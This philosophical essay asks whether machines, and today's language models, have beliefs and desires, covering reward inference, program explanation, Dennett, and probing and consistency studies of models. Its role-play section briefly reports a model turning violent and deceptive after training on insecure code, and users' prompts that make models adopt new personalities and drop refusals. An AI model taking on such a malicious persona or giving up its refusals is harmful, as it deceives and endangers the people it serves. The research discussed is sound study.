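The second account fits because it reverses both the rewards and the robot's way of choosing, and the two reversals cancel out. Suppose going to the shop has a reward of 1 and staying at home has a reward of 0.2. A rational robot picks the higher reward and goes to the shop. If the rewards are −1 and −0.2 instead, a robot that always picks the lowest reward also goes to the shop.

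More observation won't help, because the observer already knows the whole policy. Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with the case where we know an agent is perfectly rational. Watching such an agent in enough different environments can determine its rewards, except for their scale. Moving the coin in CoinRun helped in a similar way, but it relied on the researchers' assumption that the player wasn't trying to miss its target.

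### Why simplicity doesn't choose

When two theories fit the same data, scientists often choose the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov's measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest program, and argue that it doesn't pick out the sensible account.

Suppose the sensible account of the robot takes a program of 10,000 symbols. Adding an instruction that applies the planner to the rewards produces the robot's policy. Adding a second instruction, "do this whatever the rewards are", gives the account on which the robot wants nothing. If each instruction takes 20 symbols, that account needs at most 10,040 symbols. The account with everything reversed adds little more than two minus signs to the original program.

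Small differences in length could matter, since some methods halve an account's probability for every extra bit. But which of two such accounts is shorter may depend on the programming language. A language with a short command for "choose the lowest" and none for "choose the highest" could favour the reversed account. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their result doesn't hold in every possible language, but argue that it holds in any reasonable one.

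They also conjecture that sensible accounts of human beings are more complicated than the empty ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is for wine, for chocolate and for each person. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the policy alone may not determine which choices are mistakes. This part of the argument is less formal and less certain, but the other parts don't depend on it.

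Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that no amount of observation can supply them. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share some such assumptions. Some researchers have tried assuming particular biases, such as caring too much about the near future. Others start with a planner that makes only random mistakes and adjust it to fit the observed behaviour.

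A belief-desire theory already supplies some of these assumptions. It holds that a desire for something normally leads a system to bring it about, so a state that reliably gets Blanca her coffee is unlikely to be a desire that she have none. Saying that the robot wants nothing amounts to saying that the theory is false of it. The account on which it wants only to do whatever it does explains nothing, since it means making up a new desire for every action. The hard cases are in between, like the robot that loses at chess, where a system might want one thing and be bad at getting it or want something else and be good at getting it.

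### What else could narrow the choice?

If choices were the only relevant facts, nothing would settle whether Blanca was even-handed or optimistic. But facts about a system's inner structure, the evidence it has received and its training may also be relevant, and people can often look these up when the system is a machine.

Suppose a robot has Blanca's preferences about the post, and an engineer finds a part of it that seems to store how desirable each outcome is. She swaps only the settings for the cheque and the bill. Before the swap, the robot was indifferent between "cheque or bill" and "nothing". If it has the even-handed beliefs, it will still be indifferent, because the two outcomes are equally likely and swapping their utilities leaves the average unchanged. If it has the optimistic beliefs, "cheque or bill" now has a utility of (0.45 × (−2) + 0.15 × 0.667) ÷ 0.6, or about −1.33,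 so it will prefer "nothing".

If the robot stays indifferent, a defender of the optimistic attribution has to say that the engineer changed its beliefs as well as its desires. That would be strange, since the robot has received no news about the post. The test shows why an interpreter needs to know more than what a system would choose as it is now. It works only if the engineer can change the machine's desires without changing its beliefs, which may not be possible for every machine.

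A record of the robot's evidence would also help. If its camera had recorded as many bills as cheques, and the robot generally learned from what it saw, this would support attributing the even-handed beliefs to it. But the engineer would need to check that the robot does learn this way, because a faulty robot might see every bill and still expect cheques.

Training provides more indirect evidence of what a system wants. Suppose developers rewarded a robot only when Blanca got coffee. Lewis's principles then give some reason to attribute to the robot a desire for her to have coffee, and on a historical theory of content, the training may help give the robot's desire that content. But a robot with the same policy would have received the same reward even if it wanted Blanca to go without coffee and always chose the worst means to that end. To rule out that possibility, the developers would need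 to examine the robot's inner workings or rely on the principle that desires normally lead to their own satisfaction.

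## How does explaining an action differ from showing that the theory is true of the system?

People can agree that a belief-desire theory is true of a system and still disagree about what caused a particular action. Suppose evidence about the training and inner workings of Blanca's household robot has convinced everyone that it has beliefs and desires. The robot then goes to the shop for coffee, although the jar is full. It may believe the jar is empty, it may expect guests, or a steering fault may have sent it out of the door.

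If the theory is true of the robot, that is a general fact about how the robot is organised, and the Ramsey sentence that expresses it does not refer to any particular belief or action. An explanation of an action refers to both, because it has the form "the robot's believing that p and wanting that q caused event e". If such an explanation is true, the robot has at least one belief and one desire. But the robot can have any number of beliefs and desires even if a proposed explanation of one of its actions is false.

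An explanation of someone's action can be wrong in several ways. Blanca gets up at four o'clock and walks to the kitchen, and her flatmate says it was because she wanted coffee. The flatmate may have the content of the desire wrong, if Blanca wanted her phone, which was charging there. Blanca may have been sleepwalking. Or she may have wanted coffee and known there was some in the kitchen, but got up because the smoke alarm went off. Her desire and belief would then have been a good reason to go, but they didn't cause this walk.

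A belief and a desire can cause a movement without explaining it as an action. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His belief and desire caused the other man's fall, but he didn't drop him on purpose.

None of these mistakes gives the flatmate reason to doubt that Blanca has beliefs. Jackson and Pettit think the evidence that she has them is unusually strong. To find out why she got up at four, the flatmate needs facts about that afternoon, such as whether the alarm sounded before she stood up and whether she took a mug.

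McCarthy suggests testing whether a machine's action was deliberate by asking whether its output would have been different if its intentions had been different. If Blanca would have gone to the kitchen because of the alarm even without wanting coffee, then her desire for coffee is probably not the explanation. The test can mislead when a second cause would have produced the action in the absence of the first. Suppose she did go for coffee, and the alarm went off as she reached the kitchen door. Without the desire, she would have gone a few seconds later because of the alarm, but the desire still caused the walk she took.

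### The overheated house

McCarthy once had to choose between explanations of this kind for his own heating system. One thermostat upstairs and another downstairs controlled when hot water flowed to their part of the house. A third controlled when the furnace heated the water in a central reservoir. One day it was too hot upstairs. The two obvious explanations each attributed a false belief to part of the system. Either the upstairs thermostat believed that it was too cold upstairs, or the furnace thermostat believed that the water was too cold.

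McCarthy reports that neither had made a mistake. The downstairs controller had tried to turn off the flow of water but couldn't, because the valve was stuck. He doesn't list what each explanation predicts, but most of it follows from how the system works:

| Explanation | Signal from the upstairs thermostat | Water in the reservoir | Flow of hot water upstairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The upstairs thermostat believes that it is too cold upstairs. | More heat | Right temperature | Continues, as the thermostat asks |
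| The furnace thermostat believes that the water is too cold. | Stop, once the rooms are warm | Too hot | Stops when the thermostat asks |
| The valve is stuck open. | Stop | Right temperature | Continues, although the thermostat has asked for it to stop |

A thermometer in the reservoir would test whether the furnace thermostat is at fault. This explanation already looks the weakest, because a working valve would cut off very hot water as soon as the rooms were warm, and the same water would have reached the rooms downstairs.

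Someone could decide between the other two explanations by turning the upstairs dial all the way down and feeling the pipe beyond the valve. If the thermostat was reading a few degrees too low, the valve would close and the pipe would cool. If the valve was stuck open, the pipe would stay hot. The plumber found that the valve was stuck.

On this account, the upstairs thermostat was presumably right about the temperature, but the system's attempt to deal with it failed. The theory doesn't mention valves, so someone who knew all the system's beliefs and goals would still have expected the rooms to cool down. McCarthy argues more generally that beliefs and goals never describe a person completely enough to settle what the person will do next, because something outside the description can always interfere. A programmer, by contrast, can ignore the electronics of a working computer, because the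 values of the program's variables settle what it will do next.

The plumber's discovery isn't evidence for or against thermostats having beliefs. Someone who agrees with Bennett that a thermostat is too simple to need beliefs can accept everything the plumber found, and say that the controller sent a signal rather than that it tried to do something.

Diagnosing a fault as a false belief, as McCarthy suggests doing with programs, saves reading most of the code when the diagnosis is right. In the overheated house, that diagnosis would have led to replacing the thermostat, and the rooms would have stayed hot. Anyone who investigates an incident with an AI agent has to consider both that the agent had a false belief and that it tried to do something and failed.

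Attributing too much to the heating system would also be a mistake. McCarthy says that it tried to stop the water, but he sees no reason to say that it knew it had failed, since it had no way to register or report the failure. The household had to turn everything off until the whole house had cooled, then let both parts warm up together. The system was physically capable of doing the same, so it failed to do so because it lacked the knowledge, not because it was unable to. McCarthy thought that a better system would know whether its actions had succeeded and would adapt when they hadn't.

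### Does the belief do any work?

Suppose the robot went to the shop because it believed the jar was empty. An engineer can trace the trip back through the motors and switches to a pattern of charge in a memory chip. She may then wonder what is left for the belief to explain.

Jackson and Pettit answer this with what they call program explanation. In one of their examples, a closed glass flask cracks when the water in it boils. A few molecules struck one spot and broke it. If those molecules had been elsewhere, others would almost certainly have struck the glass hard enough to break it, because of the water's temperature. It is therefore correct to say that the flask cracked because the water was boiling, although the temperature did not itself hit the glass.

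The name comes from a comparison with computer programs. A program ensures that certain things will happen, while the hardware does the work of making them happen. In general, a property programs for an effect when two conditions hold:

1. Some more basic property actually produces the effect.
2. The presence of the programming property ensures, or makes it very likely, that some basic property or other will be there to produce an effect of that kind.

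In the robot, the charge pattern produces the trip. The programming property is the role property of having some state that plays the role of the belief that the jar is empty. If the camera had written "the jar is empty" to a different part of the memory, different charges would have thrown different switches, and the robot would still have gone to the shop. The engineer's record of voltages doesn't show this, because it covers only the actual charges.

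Critics object that only the realiser does any causal work. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. The charge pattern, in those surroundings, was enough to produce the trip.
2. The trip didn't have two separate and sufficient causes, as a death might if two assassins fired at the same moment.
3. The role property isn't the same thing as the charge pattern, since other patterns could have had it.
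4. So the role property did nothing to produce the trip.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that accepting program explanation means conceding that role properties don't cause anything. On Kim's reading, they are like symptoms, which only indicate that a certain kind of cause is present.

Lewis's view provides part of a reply. For Lewis, the belief is whatever state fills the role, so in this robot the belief is the charge pattern, and it turns the motors if the charge pattern does. But the critic can then ask whether being a belief with that content makes any difference to how the charge pattern affects the motors. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. Her words have a meaning, but the meaning plays no part in shattering the glass.

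Changing the robot's belief changes what the robot does. If it looks into the jar again and comes to believe that the jar is full, it drops the idea that it needs to go out and stays at home. By contrast, the glass still breaks if the soprano sings different words at the same pitch and volume, and no storm arrives if somebody pushes a barometer's needle, which is only a symptom. Changing the belief works only because the charges change too, as the critic will say, but many changes to the charges make no difference to the trip, such as moving the same sentence to another part of the memory. The changes that matter are the ones that affect what the robot believes or wants.

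So the reply succeeds as a defence of the explanation. It doesn't establish that role properties produce effects in the same sense as electric charges do, and Jackson and Pettit don't say that they do. Someone who uses "cause" only for whatever produces the effect at the most basic level can still accept that the robot went out because it believed the jar was empty.

The two conditions need refining. Any robot that is painted green and believes that the jar is empty will go to the shop, however it stores the belief, so this combined property meets both conditions. But the paint explains nothing, since a red robot with the same belief would also go. A good program explanation should leave out whatever makes no difference. It also shouldn't require every possible realiser of the belief to produce the action. The belief explains the trip a robot made with a normal memory chip, even if a very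 slow chip would have kept it at home until the shop had shut.

Some people also suspect that explanations by role are empty. In a play by Molière, a candidate doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to make people sleep. If a belief is whatever tends to cause certain behaviour, explaining the behaviour by the belief might be no better. But the role of the belief that the jar is empty includes far more than one trip to the shop. It would also make the robot answer "no" if Blanca asked whether there was any coffee, and go to a neighbour if the shop was shut. An explanation that names this belief therefore has further implications, which can turn out to be false, as they did for the upstairs thermostat.

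### Dennett's kinds of intentional psychology

Program explanation assumes that some inner state plays the role of the belief, but Dennett denies that we need this assumption. In "Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology" (1981), he distinguishes everyday folk psychology from two more scientific theories that he hopes will take over its work. He regards folk psychology as rather messy and possibly incoherent in parts.

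One of the successors is intentional-system theory. Stich describes it as a theory of the system as a whole that would give a full account of the rationality we assume when we take the intentional stance. Dennett considers it a close relative of decision theory and game theory. It is a theory of competence, meaning that it covers what a system can do but not how the system does it.

The other successor, sub-personal cognitive psychology, studies the mechanisms. Dennett calls it "sub-personal" because it is about parts of a person, such as a store of recent memories, and people don't usually say that a part of Blanca wants coffee.

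Arithmetic shows how the two differ. Suppose one calculator multiplies by adding a number to itself over and over, while another uses the long multiplication that children learn at school. Both get the right answers, so the same theory of competence is true of both, namely that they multiply. Their answers alone can't show which method each one uses, but other evidence can:

- **Time.** To work out 7 × 8, the adding machine makes 8 additions, and for 7 × 8,000 it makes 8,000, so the second sum takes about 1,000 times as long. The other machine multiplies one pair of digits for the first sum and four for the second, so it takes only about four times as long.
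- **Mistakes.** The correct answer to 7 × 48 is 336. If the adding machine loses count by one, it will give 329 or 343. If the other machine forgets to carry the 5, it will give 286.

The same kind of evidence distinguishes Dennett's robot Sally from Mary, a woman who on his view has the same beliefs. Stich reports that Sally's delays and errors may not match Mary's, which would make Sally a poor model of how Mary's mind works. To support a theory of Mary's competence, a psychologist would instead vary what Mary knew and what was at stake, and see whether her actions changed as they should.

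A theory of competence can also describe something that no single part of the mechanism contains. Dennett recalls a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful to anyone playing against the program, but the program contained no such instruction. Its early queen moves resulted from many rules working together.

Jackson and Pettit could say that this attitude to the queen explains a particular move if the program's organisation makes an early queen move likely in a wide range of positions. Dennett's view is less clear. He counts beliefs as "abstracta", things we introduce to organise our calculations, and compares them with centres of gravity. A lorry's high centre of gravity makes it more likely to tip over on a bend, and this explains why it tipped, although an engineer would never find the centre of gravity among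 the lorry's parts. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett also gives reasons why everyday generalisations about belief and desire explain behaviour, whether or not those generalisations are causal.

An explanation of this sort shows that an action fits a rational pattern. This is often all that people want to know, but it doesn't settle the smoke alarm case. Blanca wanted coffee and also wanted to put out any fire, so going to the kitchen fits two rational patterns. To find out which desire took her there, the flatmate has to ask what caused her to go. The order of events may be enough to answer that, but in a harder case someone would have to look at the mechanism.

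*Personal and sub-personal* defends a third position, based on Dennett's 1969 distinction between explaining what a person does and explaining what goes on in the person's parts. On this view, we can see mental states causing actions only when we consider the whole person. We shouldn't expect to find this causation among the mechanisms, but failing to find it there is no reason to treat beliefs as useful fictions. According to the same article, Dennett later gave up the idea that explanations of the whole person are truly independent.

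The position has some appeal, since nobody needs a brain scan to discover that Blanca went to the kitchen for coffee. But the independence can't be complete, because facts about mechanisms can refute an explanation in terms of beliefs. Finding a radio receiver in Blanca's skull would refute hers, just as the stuck valve refuted the one for the heating system. In his notes on Dennett, McCarthy concludes that AI researchers and philosophers would benefit from taking the design stance more seriously. That is good advice for anyone who wants to know why a machine did something on a particular occasion, since it may not have been working as designed.

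### Explaining an action when content is unsettled

An explanation of an action mentions a particular content, but giving the explanation requires settling only the part of that content that explains the action, not the whole of what the system believes and wants.

On an ordinary morning, the jar really is empty and the robot goes out to buy coffee. The three observers from earlier disagree about whether it wants to please Blanca, keep her awake or harm her. But they all say that it went to the shop because it believed the jar was empty and wanted her to have coffee, as a means to one of these ends. This shared explanation is therefore correct whichever of the three is right, and it would be correct even if nothing made one of them right and the others wrong.

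This is McCarthy's intersection rule, applied to explanations instead of single beliefs. An explanation holds if every acceptable attribution includes the belief and desire that the explanation mentions and makes them the cause of the action. The causal condition is needed because two people may agree that Blanca wanted her coffee and her phone, and knew that both were in the kitchen, but disagree about which one she got up to get.

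The example of the two Blancas waiting for the post shows that we can explain an action without showing which attribution is true. Suppose Blanca can ensure that no bill comes tomorrow by ringing the electricity company tonight, and the call affects nothing else. If she doesn't ring, tomorrow's post has an expected utility of 0 on both attributions. If she rings, only a cheque or nothing can come, so the expected utility is 0.429 for even-handed Blanca and 0.353 for optimistic Blanca. Both attributions therefore predict that she will ring, and both explain the call in the same way. She thought a bill might come, didn't want one, and believed the call would prevent it.

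On the Optimistic Blanca attribution, Blanca thinks a bill half as likely as she does on the other attribution and dreads it twice as much, so the prospect of a bill counts equally against doing nothing on both. If no other fact about her favours one attribution over the other, there is no answer to how much of her motivation came from the likelihood of a bill and how much from dread, but there is still an answer to why she rang.

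The usefulness of the shared explanation depends on what someone wants to know. It explains why Blanca's robot went out, but if she wants to know whether to drink the coffee, she needs the part on which the observers disagree. The shared part also shrinks as the acceptable attributions become more different. If they had in common only that the robot did what it thought would get it what it wanted, the explanation would fit almost anything the robot might have done and would hardly explain why it went to the shop.

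## Do today's language models have beliefs and desires?

Suppose Blanca tells a chatbot on Monday that she has given up coffee, and for the rest of the conversation it suggests only tea. On Tuesday she asks in a new conversation what to drink with breakfast, and it suggests coffee. Did the chatbot believe on Monday that she had given up coffee? If so, what happened to the belief? The answers depend on what "the chatbot" refers to.

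### Which system?

There are at least four candidates:

- The network. Nothing Blanca typed on Monday changed its weights, so the network itself never came to believe that she had given up coffee. If it has beliefs, they come from its training, such as the belief that coffee contains caffeine.
- A single conversation, meaning the network at work on one particular text. Monday's text included Blanca's remark, which affected the later replies. Tuesday's text didn't.
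- The assistant character. Developers train the network to reply as a helpful assistant with a certain personality, and the same character appeared on both days.
- An agent with a memory. A program around the network could have saved the note "Blanca has given up coffee" and added it to Tuesday's text. This larger system could have kept the belief overnight.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) also considers whether the beliefs and desires might belong to the computer hardware. The hardware is a poor candidate, because a company may process a user's first message in New York and the next in Texas, and one chip may process many people's conversations at once.

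In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people who talk to a language model are talking to something tied to the thread of the conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether it has real beliefs and desires. On his view, the same quasi-agent continues even if the company switches to a different model during the conversation.

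Beckmann and Butlin disagree, and think that a new mind begins when a new model takes over. They use an experiment in which the model Claude had to rhyme with the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before Claude wrote the first word of its own line, its activations already represented the word "rabbit", and the line ended with "rabbit". If a different model had taken over after two words, it would have read those words but computed its own activations, and it might have ended the line with "habit". If the same model had continued on another computer, it would have recomputed nearly the same activations and kept the plan to end with "rabbit".

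This is a good reason to tie plans to a particular model. But almost any model that read Blanca's remark would register that she has given up coffee, so a belief like that could persist after the switch. How we should count the believers in a conversation may depend on which states we mean.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation, because he thinks little more than the transcript connects one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also stores numbers it computed for earlier tokens and uses them at each new step. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier positions. Birch could answer that the network can recompute all these numbers from the transcript. It can, but a functionalist asks what the stored states do, and they guide later replies whether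 or not they could be recomputed.

### A board inside the network

Goldstein and Levinstein start with the network and ask whether its activations represent the world at all. Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from rival theories of representation:

1. The system's internal states carry information about the world.
2. Those states affect what the system does.
3. They combine in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
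4. The relations among them mirror the relations among the things they represent.
5. Some process of selection gave them the job of carrying this information.

They argue that language models meet all five. Their main example is a 2023 experiment with the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to assign high probabilities to legal moves. The researchers then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares, or about one per board.

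This result alone doesn't show that the network uses a representation of the board. Its activations might only record the list of moves, and the probes might have learned the rules and computed the position from that list. So the researchers changed the activations to match a slightly different board, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. They also trained a model without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and it did just as well in those games as in the others.

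Later researchers suggested that the network chooses its next move by applying thousands of narrow rules to the board, rather than a few general principles. That would make it less like a person who understands Othello. But these rules still take the state of the board as input, so the criticism doesn't undermine the claim that the network represents the board.

Goldstein and Levinstein use evidence from different models to argue that the other conditions are met. For the third, they cite an experiment in which GPT-4 decided whether objects counted as a mop or a pencil in much the same way as people do. Its answers depended more on the object's structure and how someone used it than on what its maker or user had in mind. For the fourth, they describe an experiment in which GPT-3, which had learned only from text, named the position of a 1 in a grid of 0s. After seeing examples for north and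 east, it also answered correctly for south and west. They count training as the selection that the fifth condition requires.

Goldstein and Levinstein also report that GPT-4o could not solve simple variants of a well-known logic puzzle about what two people know about a birthday, and that some models that had learned "A is B" could not work out "B is A". Goldstein and Levinstein think the conditions can be met to different degrees, so even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them a little.

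The Othello network shows why representation isn't enough for belief. Its activations represent the board, but it was trained to predict the next move in a list, and there is no sign that it wants to win. Without a state that functions as a desire, its representation of the board has nothing to combine with to produce an action. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore treat the question of action separately and leave open whether language models have stable enough dispositions to act.

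### "It only predicts text"

Many sceptics think language models can't have beliefs because of how they work. Developers train a model to predict the next token, so on this view it repeats patterns from its training text, much as a parrot repeats sounds.

However, learning to predict one thing can lead a system to learn about another. The Othello network learned to track the board because this helped it predict moves. Similarly, a network that has to predict the next line of a physics textbook would benefit from representing some physics. Memorisation also can't explain everything models do. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a small network that learned a form of addition. At first it got all its training sums right but did badly on new ones, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After much more training, it had learned a general method that also worked on new sums, and it had lost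 the parts that stored the memorised answers.

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that sceptics make a simpler mistake when they infer from "this system predicts text" that it *only* predicts text. This is like inferring from "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" that he is nothing else. A sceptic could reply that text prediction completely explains what the system does. Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody has given such an explanation, and that one that left out the model's understanding of what people ask would beg the question.

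The charge of begging the question seems unfair, because the sceptic could offer to explain only which words appear on the screen, and everyone agrees about those. But the argument would still fail, because a complete account of a model in terms of token probabilities would leave open whether some of its states also fill the roles of beliefs. Similarly, physicists can explain everything a gas does in terms of molecules, but the gas still has a temperature.

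### Answering questions

Cappelen and Dever have their own argument that ChatGPT has a mind, and it uses no theory of representation. It starts from what anyone can observe. If you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it correctly. They then add a series of connections:

- Anything that reliably gives correct answers about a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows something also believes it.
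- Anything that answers a question performs an action, and anything that performs actions has intentions, and therefore goals.

In "Going Whole Hog", Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, intentions and goals, and much of the rest of a mind. They start from what it does, such as answering questions, and reason that answering a question requires knowledge and that knowledge requires belief. They don't claim that these connections are true by definition, only that they are reasonable to rely on. We reason the same way about people, whose brains are at least as hard to understand as a language model.

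The argument's weakness is its starting point. Block's giant table of stored conversations would also seem to understand the question about France, but nobody who knew how it worked would accept that it did. Observing a system's behaviour gives us some reason to attribute understanding to it, but learning about its mechanism can overturn that attribution. For language models, the Othello result and others like it count in favour of the attribution, because they show a mechanism much more complex than a table. The argument is also weaker for desires than for beliefs. If answering a question requires a goal, it may be only the goal of answering that question, which ends with the reply.

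### Marion Starlight

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has compared language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no thoughts of their own. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the wind blew the page into the copier, because the author's original words referred to him.

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show that the comparison to a library can hold even when a model produces a sentence nobody has written before. The new sentence can still owe its meaning to human writers. The model takes its words from human text and combines them sensibly because that text was sensible, whereas a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

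New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and give some facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no human writer had used it for him. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires intending to use it for someone, so the name's reference can be explained if GPT-4 had such an intention.

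Perhaps the name refers to Robespierre because of a human being's intention instead. Lederman and Mahowald consider the intentions of the people who trained the model, the people who designed it, the person who typed the request and the person who reads the reply. Against the suggestion about the person who typed the request, they argue that a program could have produced the same request by chance, with nobody intending anything, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre. They find the suggestion about readers the most promising, but it counts too many things as words. Suppose a species of frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" on nights before it rains. English speakers could learn about the weather from the frogs, but the croak would not be a word for rain.

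*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* argues in the opposite direction, from the premises that a model's words have literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions and that no language model plausibly has them. So both sides connect meaning with intention in cases like Marion Starlight, but Lederman and Mahowald are more confident that the name refers to someone, while their opponents are more confident that the model intends nothing.

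The example is therefore only modest evidence that the model has intentions. Many people will feel sure that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre because they can work out who fits the facts, and they could do this even if the model had meant nothing by the name. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy with the view that new names are an exception and don't refer to anything.

The sceptical argument doesn't show that models lack beliefs, either. Someone who reads French aloud without knowing the language may not mean anything by the sentences, but still has plenty of beliefs. Models also have something that resembles an intention. The "rabbit" plan formed before the model wrote the line, guided its choice of words and brought about the ending it represented. This is much of what an intention does, although planning to end a line with a word is different from intending to refer to something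 by it.

### Unstable answers

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. If slightly rewording a question reverses the model's answer, it is hard to tell what the model believed.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare this to a student who gets full marks on one tutor's arithmetic tests but does no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor should suspect that the student has memorised the answers. But some failures have more to do with how a model receives its input than with a lack of ability. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", partly because a model may receive the word in three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as separate letters.

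People make predictable mistakes too. Many people, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, say two, although they know it was Noah's ark. We don't conclude that they have no beliefs about the story. Grzankowski and colleagues think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and desires to language models unless there is a specific reason not to, and they don't think isolated failures are reason enough.

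This reply works when there is independent evidence for the excuse, as there is for "strawberry". Without that requirement, one could excuse any failure, and no behaviour would count against attributing a belief. Measuring the consistency of the answers is more useful.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models on three kinds of problem: whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a certain player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment will turn out. They used 500 cases of each kind and asked each model 16 questions about every case. In some questions they asked how likely something was, and in others they asked for a decision.

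If a model has a degree of belief about a case, a single number should explain all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder estimated one hidden number between 0 and 1 for each case from some of the answers, and used it to predict the rest. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions for the most capable models generally scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. For the best models, the patterns in two kinds of problem also predicted decisions in the third.

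Some questions posed the same choice in different words. Suppose a model's probability that Ana is the werewolf is p. These three instructions then require the same decision:

- Accuse Ana if the probability that she is the werewolf is above one third.
- Accuse her if that is the less costly choice on average, given that missing a werewolf is twice as bad as accusing an innocent player. This holds when 2p is greater than 1 − p, so again when p is above one third.
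- Bet that she is the werewolf, to win 2 points if she is and lose 1 if she isn't. The expected gain is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above one third.

Weaker models changed their decisions at different points depending on the wording, and often needed a higher probability before betting. In the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, these differences largely disappeared. Instability is therefore a much stronger objection to older and smaller models than to the best current ones, at least for problems like these.

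Doing well on this test doesn't by itself show that a system has beliefs. An ordinary risk calculator for kidney disease would do very well on the medical questions by computing one number and comparing it with a threshold. A model that does equally well on the questions about hidden werewolves and social science is more impressive, because no single formula of that sort covers all three. Smolin and Wilder don't claim to settle whether the models have real beliefs, and they tested only single decisions, not long tasks.

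They also looked at whether the beliefs belong to the network or to one run of it. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases of each kind of problem. Each model then gave five probabilities after each passage, or 750 per kind. Typically, about half the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which passage it was continuing. So one run can believe that Ana is probably the werewolf while another doubts it. But the runs also had a lot in common, since answers from one usually helped to predict answers from another.

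This supports one of the two replies to instability that Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, that each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Their other suggestion is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe in order to achieve it. That could be true of some models, but it needs separate evidence. Almost any reply can be described as an attempt to please somebody, so the interpreter may just be choosing a desire to fit whatever happens, as in the lectern example.

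### Role play

A language model can continue a text as a doctor, a Shakespearean villain or a conspiracy theorist. Murray Shanahan and others have therefore described it as playing roles. An actor who plays Hamlet doesn't want to kill the king of Denmark. On this view, the helpful assistant is another role that the network plays, and its desires are no more real than Hamlet's.

Beckmann and Butlin think the comparison underrates the assistant. Training makes it the network's default character, and the network has internal mechanisms that produce it. In one study they describe, researchers had three models play 275 characters, from an analyst to a ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. Four directions in the activations accounted for 70 per cent of the differences among the characters in Gemma 2 27B, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. In all three models,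 the most important direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian, which resemble the usual assistant, to roles like ghost and demon.

Training has also brought out a character that nobody asked for. After researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began to give violent and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, while models trained on secure code did not. The narrow training had apparently pushed the network towards a whole malicious personality that it could already produce.

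Changing the model's character can also change states that look like preferences. Beckmann and Butlin report that Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much it favours a task. For the usual assistant, activity along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email, which tricks people into revealing passwords. When the model takes on the malicious character, activity is high for phishing too. The model seems to use the same mechanism for both characters, with different results.

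This makes the network unlike an actor playing Hamlet, who has desires of his own and acts on them when he goes home or when the theatre catches fire. If the assistant's preferences guide what the system does throughout a conversation, and the network has no separate preferences guiding it, then a functionalist should attribute the desires to the character, or to the conversation in which the network produces it, because there is nothing else to attribute them to.

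The assistant character that a language model plays can be fragile. Users sometimes find a prompt that makes the model adopt a different personality, and it may then do what it had just refused to do. A person's desires can change too, but rarely because of one paragraph. So even if the assistant character wants to avoid helping criminals, we can't assume that the next character the network produces will want the same.

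### Preferences and aims

Showing that a language model has desires is harder than showing that it has beliefs. One place to start is checking whether its choices are consistent. If a model prefers writing a poem to editing a letter, and editing a letter to filling in a form, it should prefer the poem to the form. It should also make the same choices when someone reorders or rewords the options. If it doesn't, its answers may reflect how the question is asked more than any desire.

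A weaker model changed its choice when a decision was presented as a bet, although the points at stake had the same value. A researcher who used only bets would have got a misleading picture of how the model weighs gains and losses. The strongest models choose consistently in both cases, which shows that they can combine an aim with a degree of belief, as a believer with desires would. But the instructions told them what to aim for, so their consistency is not evidence of desires, and it remains open whether they have any aims when nobody supplies one.

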